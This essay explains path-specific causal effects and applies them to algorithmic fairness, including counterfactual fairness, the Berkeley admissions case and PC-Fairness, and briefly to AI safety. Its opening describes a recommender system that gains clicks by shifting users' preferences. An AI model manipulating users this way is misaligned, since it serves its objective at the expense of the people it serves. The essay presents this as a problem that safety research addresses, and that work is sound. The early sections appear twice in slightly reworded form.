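# Path-specific causal effects: from counterfactual fairness to safer agent incentives

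## Causal graphs, counterfactuals and effects along chosen paths

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's influence on another that travels along chosen routes in a causal graph. Fairness researchers use the idea to keep a trait such as race from influencing decisions by routes they judge unfair, and AI safety researchers use it to train agents that gain nothing from certain kinds of influence over people. A lender must not use race, yet race may influence a loan decision directly, if it enters the score, or through something like income, which a lender has ordinary reasons to consider. A recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, can collect more clicks by finding what people like or by shifting their preferences towards something easier to predict. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the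 second possibility. Banning all influence would go too far in both cases, because the recommender has to affect clicks somehow and the lender has to base its decision on something. Both problems therefore require a definition of how much influence runs along one route when the others are blocked.

### A model as a graph and as equations

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the basic vocabulary with the example of a university lecture, and a slightly expanded version of that example is enough to explain all of it. Let L be 1 if a lecturer puts a course's lectures online and 0 if not. Let N be the number of sessions, out of ten, that a student attends in person, and T the student's test score.

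A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The graph here has three arrows: L → N, because some students stay at home when they can watch a recording; N → T, because attendance helps; and L → T, because a recording is useful for revision. Two paths therefore lead from L to T, the direct arrow and the path through attendance, L → N → T.

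The graph leaves open how strong these influences are and what form they take. A structural causal model fills that in. It consists of the graph plus, for each variable, a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and a random term. With invented numbers, the model might be

N = 8 − 3L + e_N

T = 30 + 5N + 10L + e_T

where e_N stands for everything else that moves a student's attendance (illness, a long bus ride) and e_T for everything else that moves the score. All the chance in the model sits in these two terms. Once they have values, L settles the rest. Carey and colleagues also require the random terms to be independent of one another, which is a stronger demand than it looks. A conscientious student probably attends more and also scores higher for other reasons, and a model that leaves conscientiousness out will break the requirement.

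An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting L to 1 in this way is usually written do(L = 1), and it differs from observing that L is 1. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the barometer on an espresso machine. The barometer reliably indicates the pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks it and forces its needle to zero, the boiler pressure does not change.

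### Counterfactuals, plain and nested

Interventions describe what would happen to students in general. A counterfactual describes how a single case that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions, such as what this student would have scored had the lectures stayed offline. Kaddour and colleagues give the standard calculation in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

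Suppose a student had online lectures, came to 6 sessions and scored 75. Abduction infers the random terms from these facts. The first equation gives 5 sessions for an average student with online lectures, so this student's e_N is 1. The second gives 70 points for 6 sessions and online lectures, so e_T is 5. Action sets L to 0. Prediction runs the equations again with the same random terms, which gives 9 sessions and 30 + 45 + 5 = 80 points offline, 5 more than the student's actual score.

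A nested counterfactual is the value an outcome would take if one of its causes had the value it would have had under a different choice. Suppose the lectures are online, but the student attends as often as they would have if the lectures were offline. Then L is 1 in the equation for the score while N is 9, so the score is T(1, N(0)) = 30 + 45 + 10 + 5 = 90. The reverse mixture, offline lectures with the attendance that online lectures produce, gives T(0, N(1)) = 30 + 30 + 0 + 5 = 65. Nobody could put the student through either case, because L would have to take one value in the equation for the score and the other in the equation for attendance. The model still defines both values, and everything that follows depends on values like these.

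### Total, direct and indirect effects

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, a method that Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, traces to Sewall Wright's path analysis of 1921. In nonlinear models, one can find a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable fixed and changing the cause. One cannot isolate an indirect effect in a similar way, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed.

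The way out is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001 and that most later authors cite by that year, stops asking at which fixed value to hold the intermediate variables. He lets each of them take the value it would have had anyway, under one setting of the cause or the other. Write A for the cause, M for whatever lies between, Y for the outcome, a₀ for the reference value of A and a₁ for the new one. Then, for a single individual:

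- the total effect is Y(a₁) − Y(a₀);
- the natural direct effect is Y(a₁, M(a₀)) − Y(a₀), where A changes but M stays as it would have been;
- the natural indirect effect is Y(a₀, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀), where A stays and M changes as if A had changed.

Averaging individual effects gives the effects for a population. For the student above, with offline lectures as the reference, the total effect of going online is 75 − 80 = −5. The natural direct effect is 90 − 80 = +10 and the natural indirect effect is 65 − 80 = −15. The total is small because these two larger effects partly cancel. Shpitser raises the same possibility for HIV treatment, where a medicine may look weak because its side effects lead patients to skip doses.

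The word "natural" distinguishes the natural direct effect from the controlled direct effect, for which an experimenter fixes M at one chosen level for everybody. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records that Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and that Pearl adopted their definition under a new name. Pearl added a matching treatment of indirect effects in terms of graphs and the extension to arbitrary sets of paths.

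One of Pearl's arguments for using the natural direct effect, even though the controlled direct effect is simpler, comes from the law. In a 1996 discrimination case, a US appeals court described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. "Everything else" has to mean this person's actual qualifications, whatever they are, so the court's test describes a natural direct effect. Applied to sex and hiring, with men as the reference group, the average natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers handled their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had the qualifications that women have, while employers still treated them as men.

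His other answer concerns a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. The natural direct effect is the drug's predicted effect if that one mechanism were disabled and the others left intact. Fixing everyone's aspirin at a single dose would give the wrong answer, because people would still take varying amounts for headaches unrelated to the drug. Setting "headache" to zero would also be wrong, because it would remove those unrelated headaches too. I find this answer more persuasive than the other for present purposes, because a lender or the designer of a recommender also wants to disable a mechanism and can't do so by fixing a variable.

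## Causal graphs, counterfactuals and effects along chosen paths

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's influence on another that travels along chosen routes in a causal graph. Researchers on fairness use the idea to keep a trait such as race from influencing decisions by routes they judge unfair, and researchers on AI safety use it to train agents that gain nothing from certain kinds of influence over people. A lender must not use race, but race may influence a loan decision directly, if it enters the score, or through something like income, which a lender has ordinary reasons to consider. A recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, gets more clicks when it finds what people like, but also when it shifts their preferences towards something easier to predict. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts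 from the danger of such shifts. Banning all influence would go too far in either case, because the recommender has to affect clicks somehow and the lender has to consider something. Both problems therefore require a definition of how much influence travels along one route when the others are blocked.

### A model as a graph and as equations

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the basic vocabulary with an example about university lectures, and a slightly expanded version is enough to illustrate all of it. Let L be 1 if a lecturer puts a course's lectures online and 0 if not. Let N be the number of sessions, out of ten, that a student attends in person, and let T be the student's test score.

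A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The graph for this example has three arrows: L → N, because some students stay at home when they can watch a recording; N → T, because attendance helps; and L → T, because a recording is useful for revision. Two paths therefore lead from L to T, one direct and one through attendance.

The graph leaves open how strong these influences are and what form they take. A structural causal model fills that in. It consists of the graph plus, for each variable, a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and a random term. With invented numbers, the model might be

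N = 8 − 3L + e_N

T = 30 + 5N + 10L + e_T

where e_N stands for everything else that moves a student's attendance (illness, a long bus ride) and e_T for everything else that moves the score. All the chance in the model sits in these two terms. Once they have values, L settles the rest. Carey and colleagues also require the random terms to be independent of one another, which is a stronger demand than it looks. A conscientious student probably attends more and also scores higher for other reasons, and a model that leaves conscientiousness out will break the requirement.

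An intervention, usually written do(L = 1), replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that L happens to be 1. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the barometer on an espresso machine. Its reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing the reading to zero does not change that pressure.

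### Counterfactuals, plain and nested

Interventions describe what would happen to students in general, while a counterfactual concerns a single case whose outcome has already occurred, such as what this student would have scored had the lectures stayed offline. Kaddour and colleagues give the standard calculation for counterfactuals in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

Suppose a student had online lectures, came to 6 sessions and scored 75. Abduction infers the random terms from these facts. The first equation gives 5 sessions for a student with online lectures and a random term of zero, so this student's e_N is 1. The second gives 70 points for 6 sessions and online lectures, so e_T is 5. Action sets L to 0, which means offline lectures. Prediction reruns the equations with the same random terms and gives 9 sessions and a score of 30 + 45 + 5 = 80, slightly better than the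 75 the student scored with online lectures.

A nested counterfactual is the value an outcome would take if one of its causes had the value it would have had under a different choice elsewhere in the model. Suppose the lectures are online, but the student attends as often as they would have with offline lectures. Then L is 1 in the equation for the score and N is 9, so the score is T(1, N(0)) = 30 + 45 + 10 + 5 = 90. If the lectures are offline but the student attends as often as they would have with online lectures, the score is T(0, N(1)) = 30 + 30 + 0 + 5 = 65. No one could put the student in either situation, because L would need different values in the equations for attendance and the score at the same time. The model still gives a score for each, and the definitions of direct and indirect effects use such values.

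### Total, direct and indirect effects

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Shpitser (2012) connects this method with Sewall Wright's 1921 path analysis in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*. In nonlinear models, one can still find a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable fixed and changing the cause. No similar method works for an indirect effect, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed.

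The computer scientist Judea Pearl found a way round this. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001 and that later authors cite by that year, does not fix the intermediate variables at any value chosen in advance. He lets each of them take the value it would have had under one setting of the cause or the other. Write A for the cause, M for whatever lies between, Y for the outcome, a₀ for the reference value of A and a₁ for the new one. Then, for a single individual:

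- the total effect is Y(a₁) − Y(a₀);
- the natural direct effect is Y(a₁, M(a₀)) − Y(a₀), where A changes but M stays as it would have been;
- the natural indirect effect is Y(a₀, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀), where A stays and M changes as if A had changed.

Averaging over individuals gives the effects for a population. For the student above, with offline lectures as the reference, the total effect of going online is 75 − 80 = −5. The natural direct effect is 90 − 80 = +10 and the natural indirect effect is 65 − 80 = −15. The total is small because these two larger effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. Shpitser raises the same possibility for HIV treatment, where a medicine may look weak because its side effects lead patients to skip doses.

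The word "natural" distinguishes this effect from the controlled direct effect, for which an experimenter fixes M at one chosen level for everybody. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records, Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl adopted their definition under a new name. He added the link to paths in a graph and, with it, the extension to arbitrary sets of paths.

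The natural direct effect is more complicated than the controlled direct effect, and one of Pearl's reasons for using it comes from the law. In a 1996 discrimination case, a US appeals court described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. "Everything else" has to mean this person's actual qualifications, whatever they are, so the test describes a natural direct effect. Applied to sex and hiring, with men as the reference group, the average natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had the qualifications that women have, while employers still treated them as men.

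His other answer concerns a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Fixing everyone's aspirin at a single dose gives the wrong answer, because after the change people will still take different amounts of aspirin for headaches that have nothing to do with the drug. Removing the drug-induced headache is also different from setting "headache" to zero. The manufacturer wants to disable one mechanism and leave the others unchanged, and the natural direct effect is the drug's predicted effect after that change. The lender and the designer of the recommender also want to disable a mechanism, which fixing a variable will not do.

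### Effects along chosen paths

Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts is often too coarse. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines may affect survival. Someone who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly would want to know how AZT affects survival when the antibiotics act as if nobody had given AZT and everything else is as usual. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect measures this.

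Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect starts with a choice of arrows along which influence may pass. In each variable's equation, the direct causes connected to it by a chosen arrow stay as they are, and the others are replaced by the values they would have had with A at its reference value. Changes in A then pass only along the chosen arrows. The path-specific effect is the total effect of A on Y in the model with these rewritten equations. Choosing only the arrow A → Y gives the natural direct effect, and choosing every arrow except that one gives the natural indirect effect. Farquhar and colleagues apply the same definition to causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the utilities it maximises.

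A linear model with two intermediate variables shows the rule at work. Leave out the random terms, which cancel in every subtraction, and let

M = 2A

W = A + M

Y = 3A + M + 2W

with A moving from 0 to 1. At A = 0 everything is 0. At A = 1, M is 2, W is 3 and Y is 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, so the total effect is 11. Four paths lead from A to Y.

We find the effect along one of these paths by starting at Y and working backwards, choosing which version of each direct cause to supply. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, work through the path A → W → Y on a graph with the same four letters. The direct arrow from A to Y is off the path, so Y receives A = 0. The arrow from M to Y is also off the path, so Y receives M(0). The arrow from W to Y is on the path, so Y receives W(1, M(0)), the value W takes when it receives A = 1 along the chosen arrow and M(0) along the other.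 The result is Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(0))). In numbers, W is 1 + 0 = 1 and Y is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2.

| Path | Nested counterfactual | Product of coefficients | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | Y(1, M(0), W(0, M(0))) | 3 | 3 |
| A → M → Y | Y(0, M(1), W(0, M(0))) | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| A → W → Y | Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(0))) | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| A → M → W → Y | Y(0, M(0), W(0, M(1))) | 2 × 1 × 2 | 4 |

The four effects sum to 11. The natural direct effect is the 3 in the first row, and the natural indirect effect, with M and W both counted as intermediate, is the remaining 8. Someone who objected to the direct path and the path from M straight to Y would object to 5 of the 11.

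In the last row, M takes two different values in the same expression, since W receives M = 2 and Y receives M = 0. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) handles this by labelling each copy of a variable with its remaining path to the outcome. The copies share one equation and one random term, and differ only in the value of A that reaches them. Having two copies of M is not a problem here because the equations are given, but if the equations were unknown, the effect might be impossible to compute from data.

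Ou and colleagues also choose whole paths, whereas Pearl chooses individual arrows. This makes no difference on the four-variable graph. But suppose routes 1 and 2 enter a variable V, and routes 3 and 4 leave it. Choosing the arrows on the path through routes 1 and 3 and the path through routes 2 and 4 also admits two unwanted paths, one through routes 1 and 4 and the other through routes 2 and 3. Assigning a value to each complete path avoids this.

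### When the parts do not add up

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total of 11 because the model is linear. Suppose instead that M = A and Y = A × M, and that A again moves from 0 to 1. Y then moves from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. For the natural direct effect, we set A to 1 in the equation for Y and leave M at 0, so Y stays at 0 and the effect is 0. For the natural indirect effect, we leave A at 0 and set M to 1, and the effect is again 0. The two effects sum to 0, although the total effect is 1.

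In an example from Pearl that fits these equations exactly, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and neither the treatment nor the aspirin has any effect without the other. The controlled direct effect of treatment is 1 if the experimenter gives everyone aspirin and 0 if no one gets any.

Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes A from 1 to 0. To find its indirect effect, we keep A at 1 and let M fall to 0. Y then drops from 1 to 0, so the indirect effect is −1. The identity gives 0 − (−1) = 1, which is the correct total effect. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

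Shpitser makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by definition. He keeps Pearl's direct effect and defines the indirect effect as the rest of the total, Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)). In the aspirin case that is 1 − 0 = 1, so the whole benefit is credited to the path through aspirin. Chiappa and Gillam define it the same way. Shpitser regards these as the only sensible definitions known that always add up and also apply to arbitrary equations, which seems too strong. One could also keep Pearl's indirect effect and define the direct effect as the remainder. Those definitions add up for any equations too, but they credit the whole benefit in the aspirin case to the direct path. The two paths produce the benefit jointly, and each convention credits it to the path that is switched on last.

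The choice of reference value matters just as much. For a change from 0 to 1, each of Pearl's two effects is 0 out of a total of 1. For a change from 1 to 0, each is −1 out of a total of −1. The path through M therefore accounts for none of the effect or all of it, depending on where the comparison starts. A lender has to choose which group is the reference, and a recommender which action is the default. A natural indirect effect of 0 also doesn't show that the treatment can work without the mediator. The effect is 0 in the forward direction here, yet the treatment stops working if the patient can no longer get aspirin.

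## Deciding which influences of a sensitive trait are unfair

A lender who can measure the influence of race along each path still has to decide which paths are unfair. The strictest answer is that all of them are, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defines this standard. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race or gender, whose influence on a decision the designer wants to restrict. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different.

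### Objecting to every path

Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for everything else the decision-maker observes about the person, and Ŷ for the prediction on which the decision rests. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received had A been a′. For a person with A = a and X = x, counterfactual fairness requires

P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. Both sides concern the same person and use the same facts, x and a, to infer that person's random terms, which is the abduction step from the previous section. On the left, A then changes to a′, and every variable that A influences changes with it, including parts of X. The definition uses probabilities because the facts may narrow down the random terms without fixing them.

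Counterfactual fairness is different from treating people alike when their observed data are alike, as Kusner and colleagues show with the equation X = A + U. Suppose X is an exam score, U is the student's knowledge, and the wording of the questions gives one group an extra point, so that A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. Two students score 5, but the one from the favoured group has a U of 4 and the other has a U of 5. A predictor equal to U gives them different predictions, yet it is counterfactually fair because neither student's knowledge would have been different in the other group. A predictor equal to X gives them the same prediction but is not counterfactually fair, because each student's score would have been a point different in the other group.

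One could also require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's attribute were set to one value or the other. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a predictor could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half while the averages stayed equal.

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not influence, directly or through other variables, because changing A then leaves its inputs and output the same. Such variables can be hard to find. When Kusner and colleagues set out to predict first-year law school grades, they judged that race and sex influenced both the entrance test and earlier grades, which left them no observed variable to use. Random terms such as U qualify because nothing in the model influences them, but someone has to infer them from a causal model, and the resulting predictions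 are usually less accurate.

### Why leaving the attribute out fails

A predictor can discriminate by race even when race isn't one of its inputs. Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see a driver's car and race but not their aggressiveness.

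Let A be race, U aggressiveness, X the redness of the car, and Y the accident rate, with X = A + U and Y = U. If half the drivers belong to each group and U has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of accidents from X alone rises by 0.8 for each unit of X. The insurer therefore predicts 0.8 more accidents for a member of the group that likes red cars than for an equally aggressive driver from the other group. If the insurer has both X and A, the best linear prediction becomes X − A, which equals U, so race no longer affects it. The insurer has to use race to subtract its influence from X. In this graph, any predictor that uses X alone and responds to it will fail counterfactual fairness.

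Including the attribute does not always solve the problem, though. In their second example, race influences where people live because housing is segregated, and the police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. The graph is the same except for an added arrow from neighbourhood (X) to arrest (Y). A regression on both X and A now reproduces the influence of neighbourhood on arrests, including the part due to race, and so violates counterfactual fairness.

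### The Berkeley case

Objecting to every path can also be too strict, as in the standard example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

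An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 30%, and neither considers gender. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the first department and 20 to the second, so 48 + 6 = 54 get in. Of 100 women, 20 apply to the first and 80 to the second, so 12 + 24 = 36 get in. The causal graph has one path from gender to admission, through choice of department.

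These admissions violate counterfactual fairness. A woman who applied to the second department had a 30% chance of admission. If she had been a man, she would probably have applied to the first department and had a 60% chance. To comply, the university would have to undo the influence of gender on where people apply, for instance by making it easier for women to enter the second department than for men. Chiappa and Gillam regard the path through department as fair and cite this case as their reason for wanting a narrower definition. If gender also influenced the decision directly, most people would object to that direct influence, so a useful criterion has to distinguish between the two paths.

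### Marking variables as acceptable or suspect

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable resolving if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the invented admissions example above passes, but it would fail if gender also had a direct arrow to admission. If no variable is resolving, the criterion forbids every path from the attribute to the decision.

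The other label is "proxy", meaning a variable that the attribute influences and that the modeller thinks should not affect the decision, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. Under this approach, only paths that pass through a proxy are suspect. Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach benevolent and the first one sceptical. The choice matters for every variable without a label. Suppose gender influences which sports an applicant plays, and the admissions office gives credit for sport. If sport has no label, that path is unfair under the sceptical approach but acceptable under the benevolent one.

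A causal path through a proxy doesn't prove that the proxy affects the decision, because the effects along different paths may cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore say that a predictor is free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of predictions stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the proxy. Suppose a proxy P adds βP to some useful feature X. The predictor X − βP passes, although it takes P as an input, because it subtracts what P contributed. Anything the sensitive attribute adds to X by other paths stays in the prediction. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical association, causal effects or intentions, and concludes that no single clear definition exists.

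An auditor cannot, in general, detect unresolved discrimination from the data without a causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this using two causal graphs that can produce identical statistics for the attribute, the features, the true outcome and the best possible prediction. The same variable is marked as resolving in both graphs, but the prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one. Any test that uses only those statistics must give the same result for both. The proof needs influences that cancel exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that people who design predictors often produce such cancellations on purpose.

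Labeling variables is convenient but coarse. Suppose some women chose the second department because an adviser told them that the first was no place for a woman. Gender then affects admission through the adviser and the choice of department. If department choice is labeled resolving, the adviser's influence is excused along with every other influence that passes through that choice. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a full treatment would judge the legitimacy of every path, but consider this tedious in practice.

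### Path-specific counterfactual fairness

Chiappa and Gillam do judge paths. A decision is path-specifically counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, put this into a formula that also covers groups. Let π be the set of unfair paths and O = o the facts one holds about a person or group. The path-specific counterfactual effect of changing A from a to a′ is

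P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a along all other paths) = y | O = o) − P(Ŷ(a) = y | O = o).

The predictor is fair if this difference is zero, and approximately fair if its size is below a chosen tolerance. The first term contains the kind of nested counterfactual computed path by path in the previous section.

In the model from that section, M = 2A and W = A + M, and the last equation now serves as the predictor, Ŷ = 3A + M + 2W. Suppose the direct path and every path through M are unfair, while A → W → Ŷ is fair. Moving A from 0 to 1 along the unfair paths makes M equal to 2. W is computed with this value of M but with A still at 0, so it is also 2, and Ŷ is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. The unfair effect is 9 of the total effect of 11.

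Kusner and colleagues give their own path-dependent version in an appendix, and it leads to a different answer here. They hold every variable that isn't on an unfair path at its observed value and let the rest respond to the change in A. W is on the unfair path A → M → W → Ŷ, so they would let it respond fully, including along its fair arrow from A, and the whole effect of 11 would count as unfair. The two versions can therefore disagree when a fair path and an unfair path run through the same variable.

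Wu and colleagues show that many earlier criteria are special cases of their formula, depending on which facts one conditions on and which paths one includes.

| Facts held (O) | Paths included (π) | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | no total effect on the population |
| none, or the attribute alone | the direct arrow | no direct discrimination on average |
| none, or the attribute alone | paths through features that cannot legally justify a decision | no indirect discrimination on average |
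| the attribute and all other features | all | counterfactual fairness |
| the attribute and all other features | the direct arrow | no direct discrimination against an individual |
| the attribute and all other features | selected indirect paths | no indirect discrimination against an individual |

According to Wu and colleagues, nobody had yet studied the criterion in the last row, probably because it is hard to define and compute. The criterion in the row above is the natural test for Berkeley. For a woman who applied to the second department, the test keeps her application there and changes only the gender that the admissions office responds to. In the invented example, her chance of admission is 30% either way, so the office passes.

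### Can one switch a person's race or sex?

All of these criteria rely on a counterfactual in which someone's race or sex is different but other things about them stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. They dispute modularity, the assumption that one can change the mechanism behind one arrow in a causal graph without changing the mechanisms behind the others. Modularity holds only if the variables are separate things.

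They use religion to introduce the problem. A graph might contain an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes the Pope is infallible". But Mass and papal infallibility are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so being Catholic does not cause them the way a thrown rock causes a window to break. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, the category itself would have changed. Modularity implies instead that "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects.

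Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same holds for sex and choice of department. In their view, the social meaning of sex includes the fact that men apply to mathematics more than women do and that people associate the subject with men. To explain why this matters for fairness, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that worries lawyers, because earlobes have no bearing on anyone's schooling, career or standing. If they did, rejecting people for them would become discriminatory. A direct effect of sex on admission is therefore objectionable because of the same patterns that a causal graph separates out as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a social category as a better basis for debates about fairness.

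Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. For them, "race" in a causal graph is shorthand for a bundle of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, researchers have put randomly chosen names on job applications, which changes the race the employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly intervene on proxies such as names rather than on race itself. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, is impatient with the whole line of objection, arguing that the many aspects of race don't show that none of them is a cause.

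Moving the intervention to perceived race or sex works well for the last arrow in the graph. Anyone with access to a lender's scoring software can change the recorded trait and see whether the score changes, without needing a theory of what race is. The reply is much weaker for arrows further back. An applicant's choice of department developed over years in response to parents, teachers and friends, and the admissions office had no part in it. Changing that choice through perception would require changing how all these people saw the applicant since childhood, and it is far from clear what about the applicant would then stay the same. The objection is therefore more damaging to counterfactual fairness, which depends on every arrow leading out of the trait, than to a test of the direct effect.

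Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not accept even that much. They consider the usual interpretation of experiments with fictitious applicants a mistake, and they doubt that admission rates under randomly assigned sex labels would settle whether Berkeley discriminated. They are right about the second point. An admissions office that ignores the label may still value some subjects more because it associates them with men, and switching the label would not reveal this.

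### Is it only a matter of equal rates?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so a lender would have to approve equal shares of men and women. Checking it doesn't require a causal graph. One of its well-known weaknesses, as Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Fairness Field Guide*, is that a firm can satisfy it by selecting carefully among the applicants from one group and at random among those from the other. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness, which was supposed to improve on demographic parity, hardly does so.

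In one direction, their argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor that works from background variables U, which are independent of the sensitive attribute. For a given U, the prediction does not depend on the attribute. Since U has the same distribution in every group, the predictions also have the same distribution in every group. Silva accepts this for the special case in which U is independent of the attribute, but that independence can fail. Kusner and colleagues note that their definition lets a predictor use a cause of the sensitive attribute that nobody has declared sensitive. A mother's race influences her child's race, so a lender that declared only the applicant's race sensitive could use the mother's race, satisfy counterfactual fairness and still approve different shares of each racial group. Kusner and colleagues would blame this result on the choice of sensitive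 attributes and would normally declare the mother's race sensitive too.

The main disagreement is over the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output, u, as a background variable. They then define a new predictor that returns u. Parity makes u independent of the attribute, and the new predictor has no other input, so changing the attribute does not change its output. Silva objects that u is computed from the person's features and attribute, so calling it a background variable does not mean it would stay the same if the person's race were different. Their features would have been different too, and the original predictor might have returned another number.

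He backs this up with a counterexample. Each person has one test score that they would get as a member of group 0 and another that they would get as a member of group 1. Both scores are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The predictor takes a person's actual score, subtracts their group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Its outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds whatever ρ is. Among people in group 0 whose prediction is 2, the prediction they would have received in group 1 averages 2ρ. If ρ is 1, that prediction is always 2 and the predictor is counterfactually fair, but if ρ is 0.5, the average is only 1 and the predictor is not. We can never observe both scores for the same person, so no survey or experiment can reveal ρ.

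Rosenblatt and Witter partly concede the point. They cite a proof by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a predictor with demographic parity can violate counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already specified, and they say their own theorem covers the case where one may build the model oneself. But a causal model is supposed to describe how the attribute influences people, so passing a fairness test means little if the model was built to fit the predictor. Their theorem is more useful as a warning to regulators that a firm free to supply any causal model it likes can pass a test of counterfactual fairness by equalising its prediction rates across groups.

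Silva notes that path-specific fairness criteria have no simple connection to demographic parity. For example, the two invented departments admit 54% of men and 36% of women overall, but they are perfectly fair if the path through department choice is fair.

### Who decides which paths are unfair

Deciding which paths are unfair is a moral judgement, and that decision is an input to the mathematics. *PC-Fairness*, for example, has a symbol for the set of unfair paths, but someone has to choose which paths the set contains. Silva says that the earlier decision, whether a trait counts as sensitive, is also a value judgement and that no automated procedure should make it.

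People can agree on the entire graph, including the size of every effect, and still disagree about which paths are fair. Kusner and colleagues accept the path through department at Berkeley because they treat the choice as under the applicant's control and hold that free will overrides any cultural influence behind it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the forces that steer women away from mathematics as the reason to worry about sex discrimination. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, connect fairness criteria with theories of justice, including responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism, which fits this dispute closely. Its supporters start from an equal distribution of opportunities and accept departures that result from people's responsible choices. Whether they should accept the path through department depends on whether a choice shaped by upbringing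 still counts as responsible.

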